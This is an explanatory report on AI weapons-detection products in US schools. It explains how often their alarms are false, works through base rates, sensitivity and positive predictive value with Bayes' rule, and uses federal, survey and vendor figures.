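# False Alarms, Base Rates and Escalation in AI Threat Detection for Schools

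## How the products work and how a screening test is scored

AI threat detection software in schools looks for signs of a weapon or planned violence and raises an alarm when it finds a possible threat. Weapons detectors drew wide attention in the United States after the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, which killed 17 people, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. Schools can buy three types of product. Visual gun detection searches security camera footage for guns in plain sight. Entrance scanners are walk-through sensors that detect weapons under clothing or in bags. Message monitoring searches students' accounts and devices for signs of violence or self-harm.

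A school board considering one of these systems needs to know how likely an alarm is to indicate a real threat. That depends partly on how well the software distinguishes a gun from a phone, and partly on how often anyone brings a gun. If a system screens thousands of harmless people for each armed one, nearly all of its alarms can be false even when it classifies nearly everyone correctly.

Companies and newspapers use the word "alert" for several different events, so this report defines three terms. A flag is what the software raises, before any person has reviewed it. A flag becomes an alert when a reviewer passes it on to the school or the police. A dispatch is the sending of officers in response.

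### Visual gun detection

About 93% of US schools already have security cameras, according to a federal figure cited in SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, and Omnilert, ZeroEyes and VOLT AI sell software that analyzes the footage.

Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection Technology* describes how the software works. The software finds a human body in the image and searches the space close to it for anything that looks like a firearm. It then follows both body and object through successive frames to judge whether the person is brandishing a gun, and produces a score that estimates how likely a threat is. According to Matthews's (2026) Newsweek article *What is Omnilalert?*, if the score passes a set threshold, the software sends the flag to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who decide whether to pass it to school security. When it announced its deal with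 Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland, Omnilert (2023) said buyers could choose to have flags reviewed by its own staff, the school's security team, an outside service or some mix of them. Once a reviewer confirms the threat, the system can lock doors, notify police and send out mass messages.

ZeroEyes' analysts review detections in the company's own operations center, where the screens stay blank until the software flags something. An analyst who judges the gun to be real sends out the image, with a box drawn around the object, along with the time and the camera's location. Recipients can include emergency dispatchers, police and school staff. The whole sequence can take as little as three to five seconds, according to ZeroEyes' *Frequently Asked Questions*. At VOLT AI, a reviewer watches a clip that runs from a few seconds before the flagged moment to a few seconds after it, according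 to Igbonoba (2025), in *AI in School Security*. VOLT AI's product also detects knives, falls and fights as well as guns, according to the company's *See VOLT at your school*.

None of this software can find a gun in a bag. ZeroEyes says its software does not detect concealed or holstered weapons, and that an object must be adequately lit and fill at least 0.1% of the pixels in the frame. In an ordinary high-definition image, that is about 2,000 pixels, or a square about 45 pixels on each side, so a rifle at the far end of a parking lot may be too small. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found that districts typically pay to run the software on only some of a school's cameras. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria while Omnilert's system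 was active. The company told Undark that the student had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running the software.

### Entrance scanners

The best-known entrance scanner is Evolv Express, made by the Massachusetts company Evolv. Students walk between two upright sensors without emptying their pockets. The sensors emit low-frequency electromagnetic fields, and software assesses the material, size and shape of each object the fields detect. If the object resembles a weapon, a screen shows staff a box marking where it is on the body or in the bag. Staff take the student aside, search the bag and often scan the student with a handheld metal detector.

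An ordinary metal detector reacts to keys and coins as readily as to a pistol. The software is meant to let harmless items through, but it does so imperfectly. According to *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026), many districts report repeated false alarms on spiral notebooks, water bottles and instrument cases. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, students hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through so that staff can tell what set off the sensor.

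The person who checks a scanner's flag stands a few feet from the student and can open the bag, while a reviewer of camera footage has only the images and may be in another state.

Scanners are weakest at detecting small knives. The Maryland Center for School Safety notes that whether a scanner catches one depends on how staff have set the machine. In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through Evolv scanners in a backpack and, police say, later stabbed a classmate with it. A scanner also covers only the door where it stands, and only while someone staffs it. At a Dallas high school that used metal detectors, a student shot and wounded four people in 2025 after a classmate let him in through a locked side door.

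### Message monitoring

Message-monitoring software collects what students write, search for or open, scores it for signs of danger, and flags anything above a threshold for a person to read. Gaggle and Lightspeed Systems are among the companies that sell it. Lightspeed's program scans browsing on school-owned devices. Rob Chambers, the company's executive vice president of products, told Igbonoba that it considers the context of a student's activity because simple keyword matching would overwhelm schools with false positives.

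These programs work only on the accounts and devices that the school connects to them. They cannot detect a threat that a student sends from a personal phone through a personal account, or anything said aloud in a hallway. They also cannot detect a weapon. They find language, and a reader then has to work out whether the student meant it.

### Who uses them and what they cost

Blad found that no federal agency tracks the use of AI detection in schools, so the available figures come from surveys, vendors and one state. The EdWeek Research Center, part of the trade publication Education Week, ran the most recent survey from March to May 2026. Vilcarino (2026), in *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On*, reported that 25% of respondents said their district or school uses AI camera monitoring to detect threats or fights. The survey also found that 21% reported passive screening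 systems that identify weapons without metal detectors, a description that fits the entrance scanners.

That result has since circulated as "roughly a quarter of districts", a slightly stronger claim than the data support. Of 753 participants, only the 116 district leaders and 41 principals answered this question. A quarter of them is about 39 people, and in a group that small, chance alone could move the figure by about seven percentage points either way. The question also covered software that detects fights, so the share with gun detection may be lower.

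The products are less common when counted by school, as vendors count them. Evolv supports about 1,800 schools, including schools in 24 of the 100 largest districts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform*, published in August 2026. That is about 2% of the country's roughly 100,000 public schools. Omnilert gave Undark a figure of more than 600 schools in 50 districts. These counts can be consistent with the survey, since a district with scanners at a single high school would still answer yes.

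Maryland has the most complete data, because all 24 of its school systems answered the state's questions. As of October 2025, four used AI video analysis and three used AI entrance scanners every day. Fifteen had nothing beyond handheld metal detectors, and most often cited cost and staffing as the reasons. Legislation could change such numbers quickly. In March 2026, lawmakers in at least three states were considering bills to require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools.

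Prices differ far more between product types than between vendors.

| Product | Reported price | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| VOLT AI camera software | $385 per camera stream per year | The company, for a Texas district, in Igbonoba |
| Omnilert camera software | $500 per camera stream per year, less at larger volumes | The company, in Igbonoba |
| AI camera software in Maryland | About $3,000 per school at the start, then $100 to $300 per camera per year | Two school systems, in the Maryland Center for School Safety study |
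| Walk-through detector without AI | About $17,500 per device | Maryland school systems, same study |
| Walk-through detector with AI | About $100,000 per device; one system also pays $10,000 to $25,000 a year for license and upkeep | Maryland school systems, same study |

Large buyers seem to get better terms on camera software. The Baltimore Banner reported that Baltimore County has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert covering about 9,500 cameras. That works out at around $90 per camera per year. The county also pays for human review. It sets aside $560,000 a year, or $5.09 per student, for Omnilert's monitoring service, according to a state inspector general's figures that Matthews cites.

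Staff may be the larger expense with entrance scanners. Each lane needs at least two people, and Maryland's school systems considered three or four per entrance ideal. One of those school systems put the average cost of a full-time employee at $82,000. A district that assigns teachers or administrators to the door instead saves that salary but loses their time for other work. Gwinnett County, outside Atlanta, is reportedly spending about $20 million to install Evolv's system.

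### The four possible outcomes

All of these products are screening tests in the medical sense. They examine many cases, most of them harmless, to find the few that are not. Each case either involves a threat or does not, and the system either raises an alert or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

Suppose that 10,000 people pass through a screening and 10 of them have the condition it is meant to find. The test catches 90% of those who have it, and it wrongly sounds for 5% of those who do not. The numbers are invented and rounded to whole people:

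| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sounds | 9 (real alarms) | 500 (false alarms) | 509 |
| Test stays silent | 1 (missed) | 9,490 (rightly silent) | 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Every standard measure is a ratio between two numbers in this table.

- The base rate is how common the condition is: 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test flags: 9 of 10, or 90%.
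- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the test flags: 500 of 9,990, or 5%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the test leaves alone, here 95%. It is always one minus the false alarm rate.
- Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alarms that are real: 9 of 509, or 1.8%.

The board is asking about PPV, the share of alarms that are real. In this example, about one alarm in 57 is real, even though the test catches nine cases in ten.

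The false alarm rate is the share of harmless people who set off an alarm, which is 5% here. People often confuse it with the share of alarms that are false, which is 98% here, and "false positive rate" can mean either. A vendor who quotes 5% and a principal who complains that nearly every alarm is false may be describing the same machine.

### Bayes' rule

The same calculation works without a table. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives PPV directly from the other measures:

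PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

The top of the fraction is the rate of real alarms, and the bottom is the rate of all alarms, real and false. With the numbers above, the top is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. The bottom is 0.0009 + (0.05 × 0.999), or about 0.0509. Dividing the top by the bottom gives 1.8% again.

An alarm from this test is still informative. It raises the chance that a given person has the condition from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 57. That is roughly an 18-fold increase, which matches the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate (90 ÷ 5). The alarm is a good reason to take a closer look, but a weak reason to treat the person as dangerous.

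Better sensitivity would hardly improve the PPV. A version that caught all 10 cases would still produce 500 false alarms, for a PPV of 2%. When a condition is rare, nearly all alarms come from the large harmless group, so PPV depends mostly on the false alarm rate and the base rate. A vendor can try to lower the false alarm rate, but the base rate depends on the school, so the same device will have a different PPV where more people carry weapons.

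Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a stricter setting cut the false alarm rate in the example from 5% to 0.5% but lowered sensitivity from 90% to 70%, false alarms would fall from 500 to 50 and PPV would rise to 12%, but missed cases would increase from one to three. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, told Blad that schools can turn a detector down to get fewer false alarms, but then they risk missing guns and knives. The control that operators call "sensitivity" in effect sets the threshold, and turning it up raises both the sensitivity and the false alarm rate. ZeroEyes puts detection ahead of avoiding false positives and relies on its analysts to filter those out.

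### Why "99% accurate" says so little

Accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of all cases that a test gets right. The test in the example is right about 9 people with the condition and 9,490 without it, so it is 95% accurate. A device that never sounded an alarm would be right about all 9,990 people without the condition and wrong about the other 10, so it would be 99.9% accurate without detecting anyone.

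A seller might mean something else by "99% accurate", such as 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. That test would be much better than the one above, but with 10 cases among 10,000 people it would still produce about 10 real alarms and 100 false ones, so only one alarm in 11 would be real. A buyer should ask which measure the percentage refers to and how common weapons were in the testing that produced it.

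The choice of what to count as a case can also make a product look better. ZeroEyes' *Visual Firearm Detection* reports more than 7 trillion frames analyzed and 4,659 customer notifications across all of its customers in the first ten months of 2026. That is one notification for about every 1.5 billion frames. Even if all of those notifications had been wrong, the company could truthfully have reported less than one false notification per billion frames. False alarms per month would be a more useful figure for a school.

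The software's own score needs the same caution. Four Maryland teenagers sued Omnilert, Baltimore County and others in November 2026, after police detained them at gunpoint over what turned out to be a bag of chips. According to Matthews, their complaint alleges that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. Developers train and tune these models on collections of images in which guns are common. Guns are extremely rare in real schools, so unless the developer has corrected for that difference, far fewer than nine in ten of the images that score 90% will show a gun.

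A school can fill in only part of the outcome table from its own records. It has a record of each alarm and can usually tell whether the alarm was real by searching the bag or reviewing the footage, so after enough alarms it can calculate PPV. It usually has no record of a missed gun, because the student carries it in and home again without anyone finding out. To measure sensitivity, someone has to carry known weapons past the device and count how many it detects, and the result applies only to the weapons, settings and conditions in that test.

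## Deciding what counts as a threat and estimating how common it is

The base rate of threats depends on what a district counts as a threat, so there is no single figure to look up. A pistol at the bottom of a backpack, a pistol in a student's hand, a plan to attack the school next month and a shooting in the parking lot are all threats. In US records, the pistol in a backpack is more than a hundred times as common as the shooting in the parking lot, and not all products are designed to detect the same kind of threat.

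### Four targets

Entrance scanners look for guns that people carry into school. Few of the students who carry one seem to be planning an attack. Many are afraid and see the gun as self-defense, according to The Trace's *How often do kids bring guns to school?* (2026). Some are too young to have a plan. In February 2026, for example, a seven-year-old in Maryland accidentally shot himself with a gun he had brought to his classroom.

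Visual gun detection looks for a gun in view of a camera. The person holding it may not attend the school, so an estimate of how many pupils carry guns doesn't cover everyone who might bring one. In October 2026, for example, a 16-year-old killed a teacher and three children at an elementary school in Bend, Oregon, according to Education Week's *School Shootings This Year* (2026).

Message monitoring looks for signs of a planned attack, which can exist for weeks before any weapon reaches the school. Buyers of all three products hope to prevent shootings, but shootings are often unplanned. Most shootings on campus are disputes that escalate because someone involved had a handgun, according to *How many school shootings during 2024-25 school year?* (Riedman, 2025). David Riedman runs the K-12 School Shooting Database, the broadest count of such incidents.

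If a school board buys scanners in response to a massacre but judges them by the pistols they find in backpacks, it has changed which threat it is trying to detect. Preventing massacres and finding pistols may both be worth the money, but the two threats have different base rates.

### Replicas, toys, knives and officers' pistols

Some objects fit a target only partly, and a district should decide how to count them before the first alarm.

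Replica guns are the hardest to classify. In January 2025, a 17-year-old in Manchester, Connecticut, pointed a replica AR-15 rifle at students and staff on an elementary school playground. That August, a student in Fresno, California, pointed a replica handgun at school office staff, which led to a 30-minute standoff. According to Riedman's *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, police believed both guns were real. Software that flagged either replica as a gun would have misidentified the object but correctly signaled an emergency.

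Official categories do not settle whether toy and pellet guns count as threats. The Oklahoma State Department of Education lists toy guns, BB guns and pellet guns under "other weapons", along with knives and chains. According to the Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury, the K-12 School Shooting Database includes incidents with pellet guns. One sensible rule is to count a replica as a real threat if someone points it at people, and to log a replica in a bag separately. An alert for a bright plastic water pistol is clearly a false alarm, even though the software correctly detected something shaped like a gun.

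A police officer's pistol is a real gun but usually not a threat. In 2021-22, about a quarter of US public schools had an officer who routinely carried a firearm, The Trace reports. If each of those roughly 25,000 schools had one armed officer on all 180 days of the school year, that would make 4.5 million school days with an authorized gun present, compared with about 5,000 students found with a gun. *Schools Turn to AI to Detect Weapons* (Blad, 2023) reports that in Utica, New York, an officer visiting as a parent walked through an Evolv scanner with his service weapon without setting it off. This was a miss if the target is any gun, but a correct result if the target is an unauthorized gun, although only by luck, because the sensor cannot tell whether someone is authorized to carry one.

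Including knives changes the base rate most. Utica's acting superintendent told Blad that the knife is the main weapon of choice for high school students, and federal figures support him. In 2017-18, schools had an estimated 3,600 incidents of possession of a firearm or explosive device and 69,100 involving a knife or other sharp object, according to THE Journal's *Violent Incidents Up on K-12 Campuses* (2019). Counting knives as well as firearms and explosives therefore makes the target about 20 times as common. Sensors also can't detect purpose, so a kitchen knife brought to cut a birthday cake looks the same as one brought for a fight.

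The estimates below use a narrow target: a working firearm that a student brings to school without authorization.

### Guns that schools find

The Gun-Free Schools Act of 1994 requires school systems to report every student who brings a firearm to school or has one there. The federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) publishes the totals. In 2021-22 schools reported 4,955 students, or 10.0 per 100,000 enrolled, the highest rate in a series that begins in 2011-12. Before the pandemic the rate stayed between 5.5 and 6.9.

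These figures measure enforcement, so they miss any gun that nobody finds or that a principal does not report. Some state counts also vary too much from year to year to be accurate. West Virginia reported one student in 2012-13, 211 in 2013-14, 281 in 2015-16, and 19 in 2017-18. Illinois went from 5 to 184 in a single year. According to Jones, Sable and Li's *State Report on the Implementation of the Gun-Free Schools Act* (2023), automated checks flagged 3,185 errors in the states' first submissions for 2020-21. The states fixed about 85% of them.

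The data are also old. As of early 2026, the most recent figures were still from 2021-22, and the Trump administration had cut NCES to five employees by March 2025. The Trace therefore used the Gun Violence Archive, a nonprofit that gathers incidents from news and police reports, and found that the rate of students caught with guns had returned to its pre-pandemic level in 2024 and 2025. The archive misses incidents that neither reporters nor police record, especially in rural areas. But if the trend is right, the current federal rate would be closer to 6 per 100,000 than 10.

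A district's own count is more specific but varies more. Charlotte-Mecklenburg found a record 31 firearms on students in 2021-22 and then put Evolv scanners in its high schools. By April of the next school year, it had found four. Atlanta, which also installed the scanners, went from 30 guns to seven over the same part of the year. Students may have stopped bringing guns, or they may have found other ways to get them inside. Atlanta's safety director told Blad that some had passed guns through windows and side doors. Either way, a count from before the scanners were installed may be a poor guide to later years.

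### What students say they carry

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) Youth Risk Behavior Survey relies on students' own answers, so it can include weapons that schools never find. In 2021, 3% of students in grades 9 to 12 said they had carried a weapon on school property in the previous 30 days, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Students Carrying Weapons and Students’ Access to Firearms* (2024). That is 3,000 per 100,000 students in one month, compared with 10 per 100,000 found with a gun in a year.

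Most of that gap comes from how the question is worded. CDC's *2025 National YRBS* questionnaire uses a single item to ask about "a weapon such as a gun, knife, or club" on school property. A separate item asks only about guns, but it covers the past 12 months and any location. Neither item shows how many students bring a gun to school. The survey also doesn't define "school property", so a pocketknife in a truck in the school parking lot may count. State results for 2021 ranged from 1% in Delaware to 9% in Montana.

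The answers do allow a rough daily rate for weapons of all kinds. About 1% of students said they had carried a weapon on one day, 1% on two to five days and 1% on six or more. Counting these as 1, 3.5 and 6 days gives a total of 10.5 days of carrying for every 100 students. Thirty calendar days include about 21 school days, so the average is 0.5 students per 100 on any school day, or 1 in 200. A high school with 1,000 students would have about five carrying some kind of weapon on a typical day, if students answered truthfully.

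Survey estimates of rare behavior depend heavily on students answering honestly. In North Carolina, the share of students who reported carrying a weapon at school fell from 3.1% in 2023 to 1.1% in 2025, according to the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction (2026). The 2025 sample had 1,692 students, so 1.1% is about 19 students. If one student in 200 had said yes as a joke, those answers would account for nearly half of the 2025 figure.

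### Visible guns, planned attacks and shootings

Nobody counts how often a gun comes into view of a school camera. The nearest substitute is the K-12 School Shooting Database, which includes every case in which someone fires a gun on school property or brandishes one with intent to harm, or a bullet hits the property, at any time of day. *How many school shootings in 2025?* (Riedman, 2025) put the year's total at 232, or one incident for every 430 of the country's roughly 100,000 public schools. The count includes nighttime drive-by shootings that a camera might never capture, and it omits cases such as a student showing a pistol to friends in a stairwell. The annual total has fallen from a peak of 352 in 2023, according to Facilities Dive. *How many school shootings during spring 2026?* (Riedman, 2026) reported the fewest spring incidents in five years.

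Planned attacks that never happen are harder to count. Riedman and his coauthors studied 124 publicly reported plots from 2018 to 2023, about 21 a year, in which there was intent, planning or an effort to get weapons. Students exposed 42% of them, according to Riedman's *Four ways school shootings are averted*. A plot that a student told nobody about and later dropped would not be counted. Riedman (2025) cautions in *Averted School Shooting Tracker* that the list relies on news reports and is not comprehensive.

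Counts of actual attacks vary by source. The FBI recorded two active shooter incidents at K-12 schools in 2025, while Riedman recorded eight using the FBI's definition. The FBI put the attack on the Annunciation School in Minneapolis, which killed two children, in a category other than education, and it left out three other shootings that Riedman lists. Riedman seems to have reached eight by also including the two replica-gun incidents.

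Education Week's tracker may be the most useful count of shootings during the school year as most parents picture it. It counts a shooting only if a bullet wounds someone other than the shooter, on K-12 property or a school bus, while school is in session or during a school event. It leaves out suicides and shots fired by officers on duty. By October 19, 2026, it had recorded 27 shootings for the year and 268 since the start of 2018, or about 30 a year, roughly one for every 3,300 public schools. A scanner at the school's front door could not have prevented one of the 27, a shooting in a high school parking lot in Augusta, Georgia, after a homecoming football game.

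The Violence Project's *K-12 School Homicides* counts only incidents in which someone died by homicide. Comparing the 2025 figures shows how much the count depends on the definition.

| What the source counts | K-12 incidents in 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any gun fired or brandished, or a bullet hitting school property | 232 | Riedman |
| Homicides | 25 | The Violence Project |
| Active shooter attacks, by the FBI's definition | 8 | Riedman |
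| Active shooter attacks, by the FBI's definition | 2 | FBI, as reported by Riedman |

No independent federal count exists to settle the differences. The NCES chart of school shootings draws on the database that Riedman now maintains, according to Education Week (2023). A vendor can therefore choose the figure that suits its sales pitch, and a buyer should ask which definition the figure uses.

### Choosing the denominator

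A district can also get very different rates from the same number of guns, depending on what it divides by. At the national rate for 2021-22, staff at a school with 1,000 students would find one gun every ten years. Suppose the school has 50 cameras, the software analyzes five images per second from each camera for eight hours a day, and the gun is in view of one camera for ten seconds.

| Denominator | Rate |
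|---|---|
| Per school per year | 1 in 10 |
| Per student per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Per camera-day | 1 in 90,000 |
| Per student-day, or per scan if everyone walks through once a day | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Per camera image | 1 in 260 million |

These units are equally correct, but the base rate has to use the same unit as the false alarm rate. If a vendor reports false alarms per scan, the district needs to estimate guns per scan. That rate will be somewhat lower than the rate per student-day, because staff, visitors and students sent back through the scanner all add scans, mostly without adding guns.

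Some published rates are easy to misread because of whom they count. KFF, a policy research organization, found that 51 of every 100,000 students a year were exposed to a school shooting in 2020-24, Facilities Dive reports. Exposure includes students who were nowhere near the gunfire, so one shooting at a large high school can add 2,000 students to the count. That makes the figure hard to compare with the rate of students caught with guns, which is a fifth as high.

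### From a yearly count to a rate per student-day

The student-day suits entrance scanners best, and converting to it takes two divisions. For the country in 2021-22:

1. Divide the students found with guns by enrollment: 4,955 ÷ 49.5 million = 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000 students per year.
2. Divide by the days in a school year, usually 180: 0.0001 ÷ 180 = 0.00000056 per student-day, or 1 in 1.8 million.

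Charlotte-Mecklenburg has roughly 140,000 students:

1. 31 ÷ 140,000 = 0.00022, or 22 per 100,000 students per year.
2. 0.00022 ÷ 180 = 0.0000012 per student-day, or about 1 in 810,000.

The district's rate in its record year was a little over twice the national rate. Both rates are accurate only if schools found every gun and each student who brought one did so on only one day. Neither condition is likely to hold, so the true rates must be higher.

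### How far a small count can mislead

Most districts have much less data than Charlotte-Mecklenburg. Jones and colleagues found that only about 4% of districts reported any gun in 2020-21, when the pandemic kept many students at home. In a small district, a count of zero is weak evidence of safety.

If guns turn up independently of one another, the chance of finding none in a given period is e^−*m*, where *m* is the true average number found per period. That chance is 5% when the average is three, so a count of zero is compatible with a true average of up to about three. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same 5% standard, a count of one is compatible with averages from 0.05 to 4.7, an almost hundredfold range, and a count of 31 is compatible with averages from about 22 to 42.

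A district with 1,000 students that has found no guns in five years has a record of 5,000 student-years. That record is too short to rule out a rate as high as three guns per 5,000 student-years, or 60 per 100,000, which is six times the national rate. Even at the national rate, a district of this size would find an average of only 0.5 guns every five years.

In a large district, a count of zero is more likely to reflect a reporting problem. Hawaii runs all its public schools as one district with about 174,000 students. It reported 1, 1, 0 and 0 students with guns in the four years from 2011-12, then 34 the next year. Chance cannot plausibly explain that jump, so the searching or reporting probably changed.

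Real differences between places add to the uncertainty. In 2021-22, state rates ranged from 1.0 per 100,000 in New Jersey to 30.3 in Alabama, though Alabama's count had risen from 40 students to 227 in three years. A small district can get a better estimate by starting with its state's average over several years, excluding the pandemic, and adjusting it only when the district's own record is long enough to justify the change.

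### Three estimates for a district

The table applies three estimates to a district with 10,000 students in 20 schools, which comes to 1.8 million student-days a year. A gun-day is one student carrying a gun at school on one day.

| Estimate | Gun carried in, per student-day | Gun-days per year in the district | Gun in view of a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 2 million | about 1 | once in 20 years |
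| Middle | 1 in 200,000 | about 9 | once in 5 years |
| High | 1 in 20,000 | about 90 | once a year |

The low estimate for carried guns is close to the national rate of guns found, so it in effect assumes that schools find every gun. The high estimate, 1 in 20,000, is based on the student survey. If 1 in 200 high school student-days involves a weapon, and about 5% of weapons are guns, as in the 2017-18 incident figures, then 1 in 4,000 involves a gun. High school covers four of 13 grades, so if younger students carried none, the rate across all grades would be about 1 in 13,000. With North Carolina's lower 2025 figure, it would be about 1 in 35,000. The high estimate lies between these two rates. The middle estimate assumes ten student-days with a gun for every gun found, a ratio based on judgment rather than measurement.

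For cameras, the low estimate uses Riedman's 232 incidents a year. The high estimate assumes that guns come into view as often as schools now find them, and the middle estimate is again a judgment. By comparison, a shooting of the kind Education Week counts would happen in this district about once every 165 years.

Charlotte-Mecklenburg's experience suggests that the rate falls in the lower half of the range. At the high rate, its students would have carried about seven guns into school every day. At the middle rate, they would have carried in about a hundred between August 2022 and April 2023. The district, which had scanners in its high schools, found four during that period. Students who left their guns at home or avoided the scanners could account for part of that gap.

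## Calculating how many alarms will be real

To calculate PPV, a district needs its estimated base rate, the scanner's sensitivity and the scanner's false alarm rate. The example below uses round, illustrative figures. "Alarm" here means any flag from the scanner, before anyone has opened a bag.

### An entrance scanner in a district with 20,000 students

Suppose every student walks through a scanner once a day for 180 days, which makes 3.6 million scans a year. One scan in 100,000 involves a gun, so students carry a gun through a scanner 36 times a year. The scanner catches 90% of guns and wrongly stops 5% of harmless students.

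1. Real alarms: 36 × 0.9 = about 32 a year. The scanner misses the other four guns.
2. False alarms: 3,599,964 × 0.05 = about 180,000 a year.
3. PPV: 32 ÷ 180,032 = about 0.02%, or one real alarm in roughly 5,600.

Staff would handle about 1,000 false alarms every school day and find a gun once every five or six school days. If the district has 40 schools, each would get about 25 false alarms a day and find less than one gun a year. The average student would set off nine false alarms a year, although a student who carries the same binder every morning might set off many more.

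The base rate in this example is twice the middle estimate above, which slightly favors the scanner. It is also close to the rate at airports. TSA, which screens US airline passengers, found 6,678 guns among more than 904 million people in 2024, or one per 135,383 (TSA, 2025). The rate varies by airport, as it does by school district. At Des Moines, TSA found one gun per 107,729 travelers (TSA, 2025).

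A false alarm rate of 5% is realistic too. When New York police tried Evolv scanners in subway stations for 30 days, 118 of 2,749 scans (4.3%) were false positives, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Some schools have had far higher rates. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports, describes a school district that had to search about 25% of students by hand, even on a setting that does not detect a Glock pistol.

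A much better scanner that wrongly stopped only 0.1% of harmless students would produce about 3,600 false alarms a year, or 20 per school day. PPV would rise to 0.9%, meaning about one alarm in 110 would be real. For half of all alarms to be real, the scanner could produce only 32 false alarms in 3.6 million scans, or about 9 per million.

A district that already has scanners can easily estimate its false alarm rate from its overall alarm rate, because real alarms are such a small share of the total that the two rates are almost the same. Evolv's online portal shows customers the alert rate at each entrance, so an administrator can look up the figure and put it into the formula.

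### Which number matters most

The next table starts from the example and changes its inputs. The low and high base rates are the estimates from the previous section.

| Case | Base rate per scan | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | PPV | Alarms per real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 5% | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Perfect sensitivity | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 5% | 0.020% | 5,000 |
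| Poor sensitivity | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 5% | 0.010% | 10,000 |
| Fewer false alarms | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.89% | 110 |
| Low base rate | 1 in 2 million | 90% | 5% | 0.0009% | 110,000 |
| High base rate | 1 in 20,000 | 90% | 5% | 0.090% | 1,100 |
| Low base rate, fewer false alarms | 1 in 2 million | 90% | 0.1% | 0.045% | 2,200 |
| High base rate, fewer false alarms | 1 in 20,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 23 |

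Raising sensitivity from 50% to 100% only doubles PPV, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% multiplies it by almost 50. Moving from the low base rate to the high one multiplies PPV by up to 100. Even in the most favorable row, 22 of every 23 alarms are false. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 45 per million at the high base rate and 0.45 per million at the low one.

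Sensitivity still matters because it determines how many guns the scanner misses. In the example, a scanner with 50% sensitivity would miss 18 guns a year instead of 4. PPV barely reflects that difference, so a district should not judge a scanner by PPV alone.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

A shorter version of Bayes' rule uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A base rate of 1 in 100,000 is the same as odds of about 1 to 100,000. The rule is:

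odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, or how much more often an armed student sets off the scanner than an unarmed one. The scanner has the same 90% and 5% as the invented test in the first section, so the ratio is again 18, and the whole calculation fits on one line:

(1 to 100,000) × 18 = 18 to 100,000, or about 1 to 5,600

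With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio is 900 and the odds that an alarm is real become about 1 to 110. Even odds would require a likelihood ratio of 100,000. As a rule of thumb, half of all alarms can be real only if the false alarm rate is about as low as the base rate.

The odds form also makes it easy to calculate the PPV if a district counts more things as threats. If 1 high school student in 200 carries some kind of weapon on a given day, as the student survey suggested, the odds after an alarm are 18 to 199, for a PPV of about 8%. The New York trial had a similar rate, with 12 knives, no guns and 118 false positives, so about 9% of alarms involved a knife. Police declined to tell reporters whether the knives were illegal or just pocket knives that riders may carry. The 8% figure for schools is probably too high, because scanners are weak at detecting small knives.

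When a scanner stays silent, the likelihood ratio is the share of guns it misses divided by the share of harmless students it lets through, which is 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. Silence lowers the chance that a student has a gun from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 950,000. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.9999% of the students its scanner clears are unarmed, but so are 99.999% of all students before any scan.

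Benchmark results for gun detection software need similar care. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a weapon detector with 94.3% precision (another name for PPV) and 90.2% sensitivity. Only 444 of the 2,191 test images contained no weapon, so the odds that an image contained one were about 4 to 1 before the software examined it. Precision of 94.3% means odds of about 16.5 to 1 afterward, so the software improved the odds only about fourfold. This calculation is rough because it treats each image as a single case, while the paper scores individual objects. The full system also applies a stricter filter and checks several frames before it raises an alarm, which should help. But 94.3% is no guide to PPV in a school, where almost no images contain a weapon.

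### Counting false alarms from cameras

False alarms from entrance scanners can be counted per person walking through, but video has no such natural unit. A camera that the software samples five times a second produces 144,000 images in an eight-hour day, each almost the same as the one before. If a student carries a black umbrella past a camera for 20 seconds, the software analyzes about 100 images of it and may misread all of them or none. If it misreads them all, the umbrella could produce 100 flags or one, depending on how the system groups images.

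False alarm rates per image can therefore mislead in either direction. A rate may be tiny only because the software analyzed a huge number of frames, as with ZeroEyes' trillions. In contrast, *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested off-the-shelf software that looks for unusual events in surveillance video. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the unusual frames, the software produced a median of about 31,900 false alarms per hour. It analyzed ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, so it was wrongly flagging almost nine frames in ten. A reviewer would see many of those frames as one long alarm, so the workload could be much smaller than the figure suggests, but software that sounds an alarm almost all the time is still useless.

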